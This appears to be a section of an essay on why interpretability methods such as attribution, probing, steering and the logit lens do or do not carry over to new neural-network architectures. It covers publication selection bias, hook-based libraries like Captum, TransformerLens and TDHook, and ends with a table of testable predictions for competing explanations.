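The history of analysis methods includes only the attempts that researchers wrote up. Suppose 50 methods need only gradients or activations. Researchers try the ten they expect to work on a new architecture, and nine do. The recorded success rate is 90%, but the rate among all 50 could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, depending on the 40 that nobody tried.

The selection effect matters most for whether a method's results are true. Only an experiment can settle that, and people are less likely to publish one in which an old method gave nonsense on a new model. The published evidence therefore looks stronger than it is on the question where the access explanation most needs support.

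Researchers' interests also matter. Barez and colleagues describe how research on vision and language models proceeded separately for years, although the two communities asked related questions and sometimes used similar techniques. They also trace activation analysis back to Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis (a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data) to the hidden states of a small recurrent network. Transformers have everything this method needs, so the long gap before the modern work on activations had more to do with researchers' interests than with access.

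### What software makes easy

Most analysis libraries for neural networks rely on hooks, which are functions that a researcher attaches to individual modules of a network, such as its layers. When a module runs, its hook receives the output and can save or replace it. Most research networks use PyTorch, where every module accepts hooks, so a library built this way can handle a new architecture on the day of its release.

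A different approach is to convert each model to a standard form. TransformerLens does this for supported transformers, giving corresponding parts the same names, so a researcher can write one script for attention patterns and run it on many models. However, the library covers only transformers, and someone has to add each new one.

*TDHook* compares seven libraries:

| Library | Accepts any PyTorch model | Lets users read and set activations in general | Ready-made methods |
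|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | yes | no | over 35 |
| Inseq | no | no | over 15 |
| nnsight | yes | yes | none |
| pyvene | yes | yes | none |
| TransformerLens | no | no | none |
| Zennit | yes | no | over 15 |
| TDHook | yes | yes | over 25 |

The TDHook paper chose these columns to highlight the library's strengths, and the table understates what TransformerLens can do, since it also lets users read and change activations in the transformers it supports. The first column is still informative. Captum provides input attribution for any PyTorch model, so someone who invents an architecture can make a saliency map for it in an afternoon, but to apply a script written for TransformerLens, they have to port the model or rewrite the script.

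Hooks have limits too. They capture only a module's inputs and outputs. PyTorch's fast attention routine returns the combined result for each token but not the attention pattern, even though the pattern is part of the model's mathematics, so researchers who want it have to switch to a slower implementation. Hooks also don't identify what the returned numbers represent, so the researcher still has to find out which module holds the residual stream.

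Software limited the use of even the logit lens, which needs only the residual stream and two parts that every modern language model has. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) reports that studies using the method were constrained by the limited model support of existing implementations, and it offers code for newer models. The newer models were transformers, so neither architecture nor access was the obstacle.

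Software can also explain part of premise three. Libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients automatically, so a network built from standard operations has gradients even if its designer didn't plan for them. New architectures have kept gradients and readable activations partly because engineers kept writing them with the same tools. The tools do not explain why LRP failed on Mamba while steering worked, since hooks and gradients were available for both methods.

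### Predictions for the next architecture

Both explanations fit much of the past evidence, but results from a new architecture could distinguish between them. The test would be fairest if researchers listed the methods and their requirements beforehand and reported every attempt, including failures.

| Explanation | Prediction for the next architecture | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
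| Access requirements | Methods that need only outputs, gradients or activations run unchanged wherever the network supplies them. Methods for particular components mostly need new rules. | Gradient methods and probes often fail on a network that has gradients and activations. |
| General statistics | KernelSHAP and integrated gradients carry over. Steering vectors and plain saliency, which have little theory behind them, do not. | Methods with little theory run just as widely. |
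| Causal theory | Patching and other interventions carry over better than methods that only read activations. | Probes and CKA run easily while some interventions fail. |
| Continuity | Methods carry over if the design keeps what they use, even attention heads. Without a residual stream, the lenses fail. | A method fails although the design keeps everything it used before. |
| Convergence | Findings carry over too. A direction from a transformer steers the new model through a map fitted on relevant prompts. | The map predicts activations well, but the transferred direction has no more effect than a random one. |
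| Researchers' choices and software | Methods in libraries that accept any PyTorch model arrive first. Those that need a rebuilt model arrive late, whatever access they require. | Researchers move methods without software support just as quickly. |
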